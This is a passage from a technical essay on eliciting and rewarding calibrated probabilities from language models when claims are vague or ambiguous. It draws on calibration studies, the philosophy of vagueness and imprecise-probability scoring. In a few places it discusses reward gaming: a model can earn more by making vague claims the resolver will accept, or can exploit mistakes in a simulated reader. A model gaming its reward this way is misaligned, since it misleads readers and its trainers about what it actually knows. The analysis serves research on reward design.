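Vague claims don't always score higher, however. "The new drug works well" scores 0.57² = 0.32 with the equal-weights resolver, less than the endpoint claim. If the model were told which reading the resolver would use each time, it could give a separate probability for each and score (0.04 + 0.81 + 0.36)/3 = 0.40 on average. The model loses the difference of 0.08, which is the variance of the three probabilities, because it has to give one number for three different questions. The reward therefore favors specific claims when the resolver's reading is hard to predict and vague ones when the resolver is lenient. With the generous resolver, who accepts any reading, "works well" scores 0.94.

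Fractional resolution can make loose claims more attractive. If the reward is a − (a − q)², an honest report earns, on average, A minus the variance of a. Under equal weights, "works well" then earns about 0.51, more than the endpoint claim. A developer can remove this bonus by using the mixed form of the Brier loss, a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q². The average reward then returns to A², or 0.32. The two forms differ by a(1 − a), which doesn't depend on the report, so the mixed form still gives the advantage that partial credit has for learning q.

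*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes a dataset, NCQA, in which the ambiguous questions are the easy ones because the marking accepts either of two possible answers. Rewarding a model on such questions does little to teach it to detect the ambiguity.

The developer can avoid this problem by supplying the claim, as in trivia and forecasting questions, but not when a model writes its own paragraphs, because choosing what to claim is then part of the task.

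### Ambiguity and vagueness

"Works well" is both ambiguous, like the question about phones, and vague, like "Sydney is expensive". Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that some words are both. "Harmful", for instance, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even if everyone agrees that it means emotionally harmful, some cases will be borderline.

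The same is true of the drug. If the speaker tells us that, of the three readings, they meant "it eases symptoms", that settles the ambiguity but not how much relief counts. Suppose everyone knows that the drug lowers pain by an average of two points on a ten-point scale. If 70% of possible resolvers would accept two points as easing symptoms and the rest would want more, the best report is 70%, even though nobody is uncertain about the drug's average effect.

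The arithmetic is the same as before, with possible cutoffs in place of readings, but the weights are harder to interpret. If a speaker chose among three meanings, they know which one they chose, and a forecaster can be uncertain about that. However, someone who said "eases symptoms" may never have had a cutoff in mind. The chance that a given resolver accepts two points is still well defined, but it doesn't settle whether any one weighting of the cutoffs is right.

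### How models' confidence behaves on ambiguous questions

Most experiments on this subject use factual questions with a missing detail, so they say more about ambiguity than about vagueness. An early one is by Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*. They wrote the probability of an answer as

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | reading) × P(reading | question),

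which is the weighted average from the drug example applied to answers. They tested PaLM, a Google model, on questions that people had typed into Google's search engine. For the ambiguous ones, annotators had written out possible readings, with an answer to each. "Where does the new Fallout game take place?", for example, depends on which game is new. These questions make up AmbigQA, a dataset that later papers also use.

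Cole and colleagues had the model state a reading and then answer. They marked the answers both loosely, accepting any answer that was right on at least one of the annotators' readings, and strictly, using only the annotators' reading closest to the model's. The table shows the ECE for two measures of confidence.

| Source of confidence | Unambiguous questions | AmbigQA, loose marking | AmbigQA, strict marking |
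|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the output's wording | 0.141 | 0.316 | 0.287 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.103 | 0.120 | 0.147 |

Ambiguity hurt the probability of the wording far more than it hurt agreement among samples. Cole and colleagues note that some of this may be a length effect, because writing out a reading makes the output longer and so less probable.

Strict marking lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, from 44.8% to 41.9%, although the model's answers and confidences hadn't changed. The ECE of the wording probabilities fell by 0.029, while that of the agreement scores rose by 0.027. We would expect this if the wording probabilities were generally too low and the agreement scores too high.

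The model was also poor at recognizing ambiguity. The best method classified questions as ambiguous or not with 58% accuracy, compared with 53% for always guessing "ambiguous". Cole and colleagues suggest that nearly every question is somewhat ambiguous without its context. For example, someone who asks "Where is the World Cup going to be?" usually wants to know the country, but a fan who lives in that country may want to know which cities.

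More recent models have the same difficulty. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that asked for any one of several right answers, and one that was ambiguous. GPT-5 wrote the ambiguous question by removing a key detail from the single-answer one, for instance by changing "the Jammu region" to "that region", and human annotators checked the result. Each of the five models tested asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, and three of them, including GPT-4.1, always picked a reading and answered without asking.

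The prompt is partly responsible for this behavior, since it restricted the models to a short answer with no extra text. Goloburda and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt could change the behavior, but they were mainly interested in the confidence measures. They found that models were typically more confident when answering an ambiguous question than when giving a wrong answer to a clear one. If a model settles on the same reading every time, its answers agree, and a measure based on agreement counts this as knowledge. Questions with several right answers had the opposite effect. A model that spreads its probability evenly over N right answers gives each one only 1/N, so it looks unsure even though every answer it gives is right.

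Each measure received a score for how well it picked out the bad answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. For written confidence, the average score was 0.61 on clear single-answer questions and 0.42 when the ambiguous questions were added. The size of the drop varied a lot, and written confidence was the best measure on this mixture for two of the models. But the marking here counted every direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, whereas Cole and colleagues' loose marking would accept an answer that was right on any reading. A model that confidently picks a reading could therefore look well calibrated under their marking and overconfident under this one.

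Models may notice more ambiguity than their answers suggest. According to Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, Su and Cardie showed that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked directly, yet answer it anyway in ordinary use. If so, models already have some of the information they need but don't use it by default.

Tang and colleagues add that a model can only account for readings it has learned. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has one answer for the 1967 film (Sterling Holloway) and another for the 2016 film (Scarlett Johansson), but a model that has learned about only one film has only one answer to give. To estimate which answers a model has learned, they ask it for all the plausible ones, have it write a clarified question for each, and keep the answers it repeats when given the clarified question. In the drug example, a model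 that missed the mortality reading and weighted the other two equally would report 75% instead of 57%. Training against the resolver's verdicts could lower that number, but the model still couldn't explain why it was lower.

Clarifying a question is another way to test where a model's uncertainty comes from. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that this reduced uncertainty most when the question was labeled ambiguous and least when the model lacked knowledge. The labels are subjective, however, and a question that annotators call ambiguous may not be ambiguous to the model.

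Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, recorded models' internal activations on ambiguous sentences and on clarified versions of the same sentences. They took the average difference between the two as a "direction" for ambiguity. Adding this direction to a model's activations while it was running shifted its judgments weakly. In one example, a model began to describe the phrase "current Dalai Lama" as slightly ambiguous, although "current" settles who is meant.

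The training method then discourages changes to the activations outside these ambiguity directions. It improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, and it did better than the same method with randomly chosen directions, so the ambiguity directions do seem useful. But two of the three test sets, MMLU and TruthfulQA, are general multiple-choice tests, and most of the gain came from reducing overconfidence. Better calibration on those two tests doesn't show that a model has learned to weigh different readings.

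### Grouping words by meaning

Before assigning weights, a model has to decide which phrases express the same reading. Suppose it lists six interpretations of "works well", and four mean "eases symptoms". Weighting all six equally gives (4 × 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.6)/6 = 0.73, while counting each distinct reading once gives 0.57.

In *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026), a language model generates clarified versions of a question and then groups them by meaning. It can also estimate how likely each meaning is, because equal weights can mislead. For example, "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could refer to Canadian or Australian money, but it usually refers to American money. The measure of ambiguity is the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one meaning has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal.

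Earlier methods have a model answer every clarified version of a question and measure how much the answers vary. Nahum and colleagues argue that this variation can misrepresent the ambiguity. A model without the relevant knowledge may give the same guess for every reading, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two rewordings of one reading differently, which suggests ambiguity where there is none. And sometimes different readings have the same answer. The tallest building in the world may be the same whether we measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, so the ambiguity makes no difference until somebody asks a follow-up question.

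Averaged over three datasets, their method separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best answer-based method. The improvement is small, and 0.633 isn't far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, but the method also needs much less computation. Using the estimated likelihoods had mixed results. For a Llama model, it raised AUROC from 0.602 to 0.635 on AmbigQA but lowered it from 0.631 to 0.585 on questions about images. Current models can often list the readings of a question, but there is less evidence that they can estimate how likely each one is.

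Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, groups a model's phrases by meaning and adds up the probabilities in each group. Suppose "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same judgment about a patient. A model might give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under an equivalent prompt. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for "urgent" is 0.60 both times. Dixon then uses a further step, fitted on separate data, to convert the grouped probabilities into probabilities of the patient's actual state. This step might turn the 0.60 into a 0.51 probability that the patient needs urgent care.

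In experiments with financial text and simulated data, probabilities obtained from phrases did better than the numbers the same models wrote out. They were largely stable under paraphrase, but the order of the evidence still affected them. The method also requires someone to list the possible states in advance and decide which phrases belong to each. That is reasonable for "urgent" and "routine". For "works well", that person has to decide whether a drug that eases symptoms without lowering mortality counts as "works" or "doesn't work", which the vague claim left open.

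Another option is to keep the possibilities separate in the output. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give several answers, each with its own confidence and its own Brier penalty. On questions with some of the supporting paragraphs removed, the model's lists contained 0.27 right answers on average, compared with 0.22 for repeated samples from a single-answer model. The confidences can be rough. In one medical example, the model reasoned that bronchitis was less likely than pneumonia but gave both 30%. The uncertainty in these questions comes from missing information, so the experiment doesn't show that models can do the same for loosely worded claims. If they could, the output for the drug would be three probabilities, one for each reading, and the forecaster wouldn't need to guess the resolver's weights.

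### Using the average reader's interpretation

Training could use the average reader's interpretation of a claim, since words mean what people generally take them to mean. A developer could find that interpretation with a survey. This would work well for many claims. If 95% of readers understand a sentence the same way, the remaining 5% can move the best report by at most five percentage points.

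For "works well", though, "the average reader" could describe several resolvers. Suppose a survey finds that 40% of readers think of mortality, 30% of symptoms and 30% of the endpoint. If the resolver is a randomly chosen reader, the best report is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 53%. If the resolver always uses the most common reading, the best report is 20%. If the claim counts as true only when most readers would mark it true, at least two of the three outcomes have to occur, and the best report is 62% when they are independent. The survey results are compatible with all three resolvers, so a developer has to choose one before training.

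The developer also has to decide whom to survey. If heart specialists have the survival-minded weights and patients have the comfort-minded ones, an equal mixture of the two groups gives a best report of 56%. That is 21 points away from the best report for either group alone, which was 35% for the specialists and 77% for the patients.

In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) doubt that there is always a fixed interpretation. They study descriptions such as "original" or "interesting", whose meaning depends on the user. People may not be able to say what they mean at first, and may change their minds once they see how a computer program applies the description. A survey would record their interpretation at only one point in this process. However, Holter and colleagues found that people broadly agree about which descriptions are more open to interpretation. A model might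 therefore learn to recognize claims that an average summarizes poorly, and ask a clarifying question or list the readings instead.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues are more worried about one interpretation being applied everywhere. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to check its library for books depicting "sex acts", which a state law prohibited. When officials or judges settle the meaning of such a term, others can see who decided and challenge the reasoning, but a reading built into a widely used model is harder to notice and contest. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiments to measure how often this causes harm. They also accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful. An average makes the problem less obvious, because a single percentage doesn't show that readers disagreed.

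Scoring a claim by the average reader's verdict does not remove the incentive to be vague. A model trained this way still does best by making claims that nearly all readers will accept, such as "the drug shows promise for some patients".

A developer could still use the average reader as the resolver if the output states which readers are included. "56% of a mixed group of patients and specialists would agree that this drug works well" is a precise claim that a survey could check. A patient deciding whether to take the drug would probably learn more from the separate probabilities for each reading: 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6.

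## Whether a vague claim has a probability at all

A forecast of how readers would judge "the drug works well" gives a probability for the readers' judgment. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that the claim itself has a probability. In *Why I'm Not a Bayesian* (2024), he describes Bayesian reasoning as assigning degrees of belief to propositions that are either true or false. His first objection is that ordinary sentences rarely express such propositions.

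Some sentences are vague because words like "large" and "happy" have no sharp boundary. Others are approximate. If Ngo says there is a grocery store 500 meters from his house, that is probably roughly true but not exactly true. Nearly all sentences also depend on context. Ngo borrows an example in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and a friend says yes, meaning the water in the cells of an eggplant.

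David Chapman discusses the story in *purpose of meaning*, a chapter of his online book *Meaningness*. He says in the book's *Appendix* (2020) that he took it from *Understanding Computers and Cognition* by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. The friend's answer is useless to someone who is thirsty, but in a laboratory it could warn someone about to store a chemical that a trace of water would spoil. Ngo concludes that truth comes in degrees, from "false in almost any sense" to "true in almost any sense".

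Chapman goes further and denies that the listener is choosing between two definitions of "water". Someone might say yes because there is some weak lemonade in the refrigerator, which might be just what the thirsty person needs, though nobody would list lemonade as a meaning of "water". In Meaningness' *“Fruits are tasty.” Do you believe that, or not?*, he argues that theories based on probability can't work without definite beliefs and outcomes, and that most of them ignore this problem.

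### Replies to Ngo

In the comments on Ngo's essay, the researcher John Wentworth objected that a degree of truth omits the interesting information. People interpret "large" in several ways depending on context, and you can't tell from a single number which interpretation applies. In the grocery store example, the useful quantity is the size of the error in meters. Wentworth thought a Bayesian could handle context by giving the sentence a context-free interpretation within a larger model of the world that includes a variable for what the speaker meant.

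Ngo replied that this variable may not represent anything. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, but has never considered whether humanity would count as extinct if our descendants had become a different species through genetic engineering, or if people existed only as computer uploads. Ngo thinks there is no fact about whether the friend's claim included these possibilities.

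Wentworth accepted that someone could know every physical fact about the friend and still be uncertain about the meaning. He compared this to uncertainty about the temperature of an ideal gas, when temperature is treated as a parameter in a statistical model. Someone who knows the velocity of every particle can estimate the parameter very closely but not exactly. He said that nothing would resolve the remaining uncertainty.

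This answer may preserve Bayesian reasoning, but it provides no observed outcome against which to score a probability. A model could still use such a variable internally, and a developer could score the predictions that result, such as a forecast of the resolver's verdict.

Another commenter, Abram Demski, agreed that context-dependent sentences can in principle be rewritten in a language without context-dependence. He defended degrees of truth for a different reason. A language whose sentences can be about their own truth contains paradoxes, such as "this sentence is false", which can't be true or false. If that sentence has degree of truth v, and calling it false has degree 1 − v, then v = ½ is consistent. Adding only one extra value isn't enough, because "this sentence is either false or half true" is then paradoxical too. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz's system avoids these paradoxes by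 using the whole range from 0 to 1 and excluding predicates that change abruptly, such as "less than completely true". The paradoxes are a reason to use degrees of truth, but they don't determine the degree for "Sydney is expensive".

Ngo conceded to Wentworth that fuzzy truth-values don't help much with single propositions. His larger proposal is to judge whole models. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it seems to imply that every point on the surface is equally far from the center, in which case there would be no mountains. Ngo would rather say that the spherical model is closer to the truth than a flat one. He admits that he can't define this closeness, and he later said that opening the essay with fuzzy truth-values was a mistake.

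### Credit for being close

A scoring rule might reward closeness by penalizing probability placed on answers far from the truth more than probability placed on answers near it. Douven's *Scoring in Context* shows that one natural way of doing this makes the rule improper. For example, a teacher might think a student has a 10% chance of an A, 50% of a B and 40% of a C. The rule multiplies the squared error for each grade by a weight that is larger for grades further from the true one. With Douven's weights, the teacher gets the best expected score by reporting 14.6%, 54.8% and 30.6%.

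Douven proves that every rule of this form is improper if it gives more weight to more distant errors. If the teacher adopted the recommended numbers as beliefs and repeated the calculation, the best report would change again. After 442 rounds it would settle at about 8%, 83% and 8%, even though the teacher had learned nothing new about the student. He thinks this is a serious fault in a rule for eliciting beliefs, though perhaps not in a rule with another purpose.

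But other rules can give credit for closeness and stay strictly proper. One is the ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier losses for "the grade is an A" and "the grade is at least a B". If the student gets a C, both claims are false, and the teacher's loss is 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37. A colleague who had swapped the chances of an A and a B would lose 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61. The score is proper because it is a sum of proper scores for precise claims. We could treat the distance to the grocery store in the same way, with probabilities for "within 450 meters", "within 500 meters" and so on. This method needs an agreed scale, and "works well" doesn't have one.

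### Joe, who may be rich

Philosophers' theories of vagueness give different probabilities for the same claim. Suppose a forecaster is assessing the claim "Joe is rich" but hasn't seen Joe's accounts. She thinks there is a 40% chance that he is clearly rich, a 30% chance that he clearly isn't, and a 30% chance that he is a borderline case.

Timothy Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that "rich" has an exact boundary, which nobody can know. If so, "Joe is rich" is either true or false, and a forecaster can be uncertain about both Joe's money and the boundary. If the forecaster gives a 40% chance that Joe is clearly rich and a 30% chance that he is borderline, and a borderline Joe is equally likely to fall on either side, the probability that Joe is rich is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 55%, and the probability that he isn't is 45%.

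There is a short argument that "rich" has an exact boundary, absurd as that sounds. Field (2000) presents it as a puzzle in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Joe is rich or he isn't. If he is rich, it is a fact that he is, and if he isn't, it is a fact that he isn't. So there is a fact of the matter either way.

Hartry Field objects that the same argument would show that there is an objective fact about whether chocolate ice cream is better than coffee ice cream. He accepts that there are facts we can't know, such as certain details of the inside of a black hole, but finds it incredible that Joe's being rich is one of them. Defenders of the hidden boundary sometimes reply that knowing about the black hole is only physically impossible, while knowing about a borderline case is conceptually impossible. Field answers that if the boundary is a real fact, our inability to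 detect it is just a limitation of human faculties, so the distinction doesn't help.

Even if Williamson is right, a developer can't train a model on the hidden boundary, because the resolver doesn't know where it is.

Supervaluationists think many boundaries for "rich" are acceptable. On their view, a sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable boundary, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. "Joe is rich or Joe isn't rich" is therefore true even if Joe is a borderline case and neither half is true. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* describes a standard reading of Aristotle with the same pattern, in which a claim about an unsettled future event is neither true nor false, but the statement that either the claim or its negation holds is still true.

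This leaves open how strongly to believe that Joe is rich. One version of the theory gives each sharpening a weight and sets the degree of belief in a sentence to the total weight of the sharpenings that make it true. If sharpenings with half the total weight count a borderline Joe as rich, the answer is again 55%. If the degree of belief should instead be the probability that the sentence is true under every sharpening, "Joe is rich" gets only 40% and its negation 30%.

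Other philosophers accept degrees of truth. On Nicholas Smith's account, a person's degree of belief in a claim is its expected degree of truth. If "Joe is rich" is half true when Joe is a borderline case, the forecaster's degree of belief is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 55%. This is the same calculation as fractional resolution. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2017) argues that Smith's account fails, and that we shouldn't expect a theory of what vague sentences mean to yield a uniform theory of belief.

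Degree theories also disagree about combining claims. In standard fuzzy logic, "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two, and "A or B" is as true as the truer one. If Joe is borderline rich, "Joe is rich and not rich" is then half true, which seems wrong. Suppose also that Ann is clearly rich and borderline tall, while Bea is borderline both. The rule makes "rich and tall" half true of each, although Ann is surely the better example.

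Dorothy Edgington avoids these results by making degrees of truth obey the laws of probability. A contradiction then has degree 0, and "rich or not rich" has degree 1. Her approach also explains the old puzzle in which removing a dollar never seems to make a rich person poor. In probability theory, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the total uncertainty of its premises. If each of 1,000 steps is 0.001 short of completely true, the shortfalls can add up to 1, so the conclusion can be completely false.

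Stephen Schiffer distinguishes two kinds of partial belief, ordinary uncertainty and an attitude special to vagueness, which follow different rules. For two independent coin tosses, believing to degree 0.5 that each will land heads gives 0.25 for both landing heads. If Joe is borderline rich and borderline tall, Schiffer allows 0.5 for each claim and 0.5 for both together. Schiffer also holds that vagueness is a psychological phenomenon and that it can be indeterminate whether classical logic applies to it. Field (2016) discusses these two claims in *Vagueness, partial belief, and logic*. A scoring rule that accepts one number per claim can't record which kind of belief the number expresses.

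The table leaves out Schiffer's theory because it doesn't reduce to one ordinary probability. For theories that need a figure for how the borderline cases divide, the table uses an assumed even split.

| Account | Rich | Not rich | Rich or not rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden boundary | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Weighted sharpenings | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Belief follows truth under all sharpenings | 40% | 30% | 100% |
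| Expected truth, fuzzy logic | 55% | 45% | 85% |
| Expected truth, Edgington's rules | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Rejection of "Joe is rich or not rich" | 40% | 30% | 70% |

### How the probabilities can sum to 70%

For any two claims A and B, ordinary probabilities satisfy

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

If B is the negation of A, the right-hand side is normally 1 + 0, so the two probabilities sum to 1. Anyone who gives 40% to "Joe is rich" and 30% to "Joe is not rich" has to change something.

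One option is to reject the law of excluded middle, which says that every claim of the form "A or not A" is true. The forecaster's belief in "Joe is rich or not rich" is then 70%, the chance that Joe isn't borderline, and the equation still holds. The other option is to keep the law and give up the equation. Belief in a claim is then the chance that it is clearly true, so the chance that Joe is borderline counts toward "rich or not rich" but toward neither "rich" nor "not rich".

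Field suggests that to treat a question as indeterminate is to have beliefs like these, in which the two answers get less than 100% in total. He first explored this idea while keeping the law of excluded middle, which he rejected in later work. The idea's appeal is that the missing 30% reflects the possibility of a borderline case, whereas someone who thinks a borderline case is impossible could also give 55% and 45%.

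*Indeterminacy and Triviality* shows that this way of thinking is hard to limit. It starts from the principle that anyone who is certain of a claim should be certain that it is determinately true. Betting gives the principle some support. A person who is certain that Frida is tall should be willing to stake a fortune on it to win a cent, but that bet looks unwise if it may be indeterminate whether she is tall.

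Suppose the forecaster becomes certain that Joe is rich. By the principle, the forecaster must then be certain that he is not borderline. If the forecaster updates by ordinary conditional probability, they must already have given zero probability to "Joe is rich, but only a borderline case". The probability that he is rich is therefore the probability that he is clearly rich, which is 40%. The same reasoning gives 30% for "not rich". Someone who is certain that Joe is borderline must give 0% to both "rich" and "not rich".

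That may be tolerable for Joe. But some philosophers think claims about the future are still indeterminate. Heads and tails would then each get 0% for tomorrow's toss of a fair coin, which would make forecasting pointless.

For a model in training, whether a vague claim has a probability depends on how the resolver treats borderline cases. For example, the developer might score "Joe is rich" and "Joe is not rich" as separate claims under the Brier rule.

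| If Joe is borderline, the resolver | Best report for "rich" | Best report for "not rich" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks both claims false | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Marks both half true | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Cancels both questions | 57% | 43% | 100% |
| Marks both true | 70% | 60% | 130% |

The reports are forecasts of the resolver's verdicts, so none of this requires a new scoring rule. The resolver can reject both claims or accept both, so the two reports don't have to sum to 1. If a model learned the 70% pattern, that wouldn't show that Field is right about vagueness.

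### Reporting a range

The forecaster could also give a range for the chance that Joe is rich, from 40% if no borderline cases count to 70% if they all do. Statisticians call such ranges imprecise probabilities. No single score can reward honest ranges in the way the Brier score rewards honest single probabilities.

Suppose a developer scores a range by averaging the Brier losses at its two ends. The range from 40% to 70% then has a loss of 0.225 if the claim is true and 0.325 if it is false. A plain 55% has losses of 0.2025 and 0.3025, so it does better in both cases. The developer could subtract 0.03 from the loss of any range, which lowers this range's losses to 0.195 and 0.295. But a forecaster who believes exactly 55% would then expect a loss of 0.24 from giving the range and 0.2475 from giving 55%, and so would have a reason to pretend to be unsure.

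Every choice of discount has this problem. Each precise report has a pair of Brier losses, one for each outcome, and these pairs form a curve on a graph that bends toward the origin. A range must also have a pair of losses. If that pair lies on or above the curve, some precise report does at least as well whatever the outcome, so the forecaster has no need to report the range. If it lies below the curve, a straight line separates it from the curve, and the line's slope corresponds to a probability p. A forecaster who believes exactly p then does better on average by reporting the range.

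Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a general version in 2012. No rule for scoring lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper if the score is a single real number, depends only on the report and the outcome, and changes only slightly when the report changes slightly. They also showed that, for some ways of making decisions, a score with two parts can be strictly proper if the second part only breaks ties in the first.

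In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general theorem to argue against the philosopher James Joyce. He held that how rational beliefs are depends on how close they come to the truth, and also that a set of probabilities can represent a rational person's beliefs. These two views are incompatible if closeness to the truth means a score of this kind.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) reaches an even starker result with a stricter definition of properness. Under this definition, reporting the honest range must have at least as good an expected score as any other report, for every probability in that range. A forecaster who knows nothing has the range from 0% to 100%, which includes certainty in both directions, so reporting that range must get the best possible score whatever happens. Forecasters with narrower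 beliefs must expect to score at least as well with their own honest reports. Every report other than exactly 0% or 100% must therefore get that same score, which leaves forecasters no incentive to choose one of these reports over another.

### Two ways to elicit a range

Singh, Chau and Muandet avoid their result by including the decision-maker who will use the forecast. The decision-maker has to turn the range of probabilities into a decision, perhaps by averaging them or by preparing for the worst. The forecaster gets a share of the decision-maker's payoff plus a fixed fee.

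If the forecaster knows in advance that the decision-maker will average the two ends of a range, an honest report does as well as any other, but so does any report with the same midpoint. Reports of "40% to 70%", "50% to 60%" and "55%" all lead to the same decision and the same payment. Singh, Chau and Muandet compare the probabilities in a range to voters and a fixed weighted average to a dictatorship, because one probability determines the result. A forecaster who knows the weights can report that probability instead of the range.

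So the decision-maker draws the weights at random after receiving the report. The forecaster knows only how likely the different weights are. Suppose the payoff is the negative Brier loss, and the decision-maker picks a point in the range, with every position between the bottom and the top equally likely. If the report is off by d₀ at the bottom and d₁ at the top, the extra expected loss is

(d₀² + d₀d₁ + d₁²) / 3.

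This is zero only when both ends are honest. A forecaster whose range is 40% to 70% loses an extra 0.0075 by reporting 55%.

The calculation assumes that the forecaster adopts the same random weights. The forecaster has to evaluate the report as though the probability were 70% if the decision-maker draws the top of the range, and 40% if she draws the bottom. Somebody who hasn't settled on a probability might accept this.

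Ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't reproduce it. Training averages the reward over actual outcomes, and how often the event happens doesn't depend on the decision-maker's draw. If such events happen 55% of the time, the best report is the single probability 55%. Reporting a range from 40% to 70% would add 0.0075 to the expected loss, which equals the theory's penalty for collapsing that range. Singh, Chau and Muandet leave applications to machine learning for later work, and this looks like a serious obstacle to using their score directly as a reward.

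The method also needs a decision in which each probability has a different best action, such as choosing a number to be scored by the Brier score. Choosing whether to take an umbrella isn't enough, because taking it is best for every chance of rain above some threshold.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep an ordinary strictly proper rule and ask for every forecast the person finds acceptable. If an acceptable forecast must be best under at least one of the person's probabilities, the acceptable forecasts are exactly those probabilities, even if there are gaps between them. If a forecast is acceptable whenever no alternative beats it under all of the person's probabilities, the acceptable forecasts also include the values in those gaps.

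A cautious forecaster who wants to minimize the worst-case loss gives only one number. If their range is 40% to 70%, they report 50% under the Brier score, because that guarantees a loss of 0.25. Under another strictly proper rule in the paper, they report about 58%. So Schervish and colleagues' method can recover a range from people who decide in the right way, but the score doesn't reward them for listing every acceptable forecast.

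### Thin evidence and several readings

A forecaster may give a range of probabilities because evidence is lacking or because the claim is loosely worded, and new information affects the two kinds of range differently. Suppose the range is 20% to 90% for the precise claim that an untested drug lowers mortality. A large enough trial should move the whole range close to 0% or 100%.

The earlier claim that a drug "works well" could produce the same range, since its three readings had probabilities of 20%, 60% and 90%. If the trial shows that the drug eases symptoms but doesn't lower mortality, the probability of one reading rises to 100% and that of another falls to 0%. The range gets wider even though everyone now knows more about the drug.

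Singh, Chau and Muandet's framework treats a set of probabilities as equivalent to the same set with the gaps filled in, so the probabilities for the three readings are indistinguishable from an unbroken range of 20% to 90%. Schervish and colleagues' first test for acceptable forecasts could recover the three numbers, but it wouldn't show which number belongs to mortality and which to symptoms.

The forecaster's range of 40% to 70% for "Joe is rich" comes both from not knowing how much money Joe has and from the vagueness of "rich". If the forecaster learns from Joe's accounts that he is clearly rich, the range shrinks to 100%. If he turns out to be a borderline case, it widens to 0% to 100%, even though the forecaster now knows exactly how much money he has.

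## Scoring the forecast that a reader makes from the text

Someone who reads that Joe is rich may only want to know whether he will repay a loan by December. That question has a yes-or-no answer, even if "Joe is rich" is too vague to have one. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) use this difference to train language models in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. A reader sees the text and answers a precise question with probabilities, and the method scores those probabilities rather than the sentences of the text.

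Their example is a doctor who reads a model's clinical note and later has to choose a treatment. If the note gives 60% to Condition A and mentions B and C as possibilities, the doctor can forecast 60% for A and decide accordingly. A model is "linguistically calibrated" for a particular reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated. The reward is

log f(x, z)ᵧ,

where z is the text, x is the question, and f(x, z)ᵧ is the probability that the reader gives to the right answer y. This is the log score applied to the reader. A paragraph full of safe claims earns nothing extra unless the claims help with the question, which weakens the incentive to be vague.

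### Two stages of training

The method needs many questions with known answers. Band and colleagues took theirs from TriviaQA and had a language model turn each one into a request for a paragraph on the topic.

The first stage, summary distillation, teaches the model to express confidence. The untrained model writes many paragraphs for the same request, and a second language model merges them into one, basing its confidence in each claim on how often the claim appears. If 90% of the paragraphs name Alt-J as the band and 5% name Blur, the summary gives Alt-J a probability of about 90% and mentions Blur as unlikely. The original model then trains on these summaries so that it can write such a paragraph in one attempt.

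The second stage is reinforcement learning with the log score. Human readers would be too slow for this, so Band and colleagues trained a simulated reader to imitate the forecasts of a larger language model. One part of this reader lists the possible answers found in the paragraph, and another gives each answer a probability.

These probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, and the best possible log score is log 1 = 0, so a paragraph that led the simulated reader to give 100% to each of two answers would get the top score if either was right. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtract λ × |1 − total probability|, with λ above 1. If one of the two answers is right, giving each 100% now scores below −1, while giving each 50% scores about −0.69. A further penalty keeps the model close to its first-stage version, because a model that drifts too far may learn to exploit the simulated reader's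 mistakes.

### Results for Llama 2 7B

Band and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 7B and compared it with a version trained on the same questions to write paragraphs that included the right answer but no confidence statements. Readers had to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text.

On new TriviaQA questions, both simulated readers and human crowdworkers made forecasts with much lower ECE, and equal or better accuracy, when they read the calibrated model's paragraphs. Results for simulated readers were similar on quiz, science and biomedical questions from other datasets. The forecasts covered a wide range of probabilities, so the low ECE didn't come from repeating one average success rate. Calibration was comparable to that of several GPT-4 baselines, although GPT-4 got far more answers right.

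The researchers also asked for biographies of 500 people, a task the model had not trained on. They removed subjective claims and checked the rest one by one against Wikipedia. The calibrated model again had better ECE and accuracy than models without confidence statements. Even the first-stage model was more accurate than the one trained for factual accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this partly to its making more claims that were less precise but still correct. So less precise wording could again raise the score when claims were scored without a reader's forecast.

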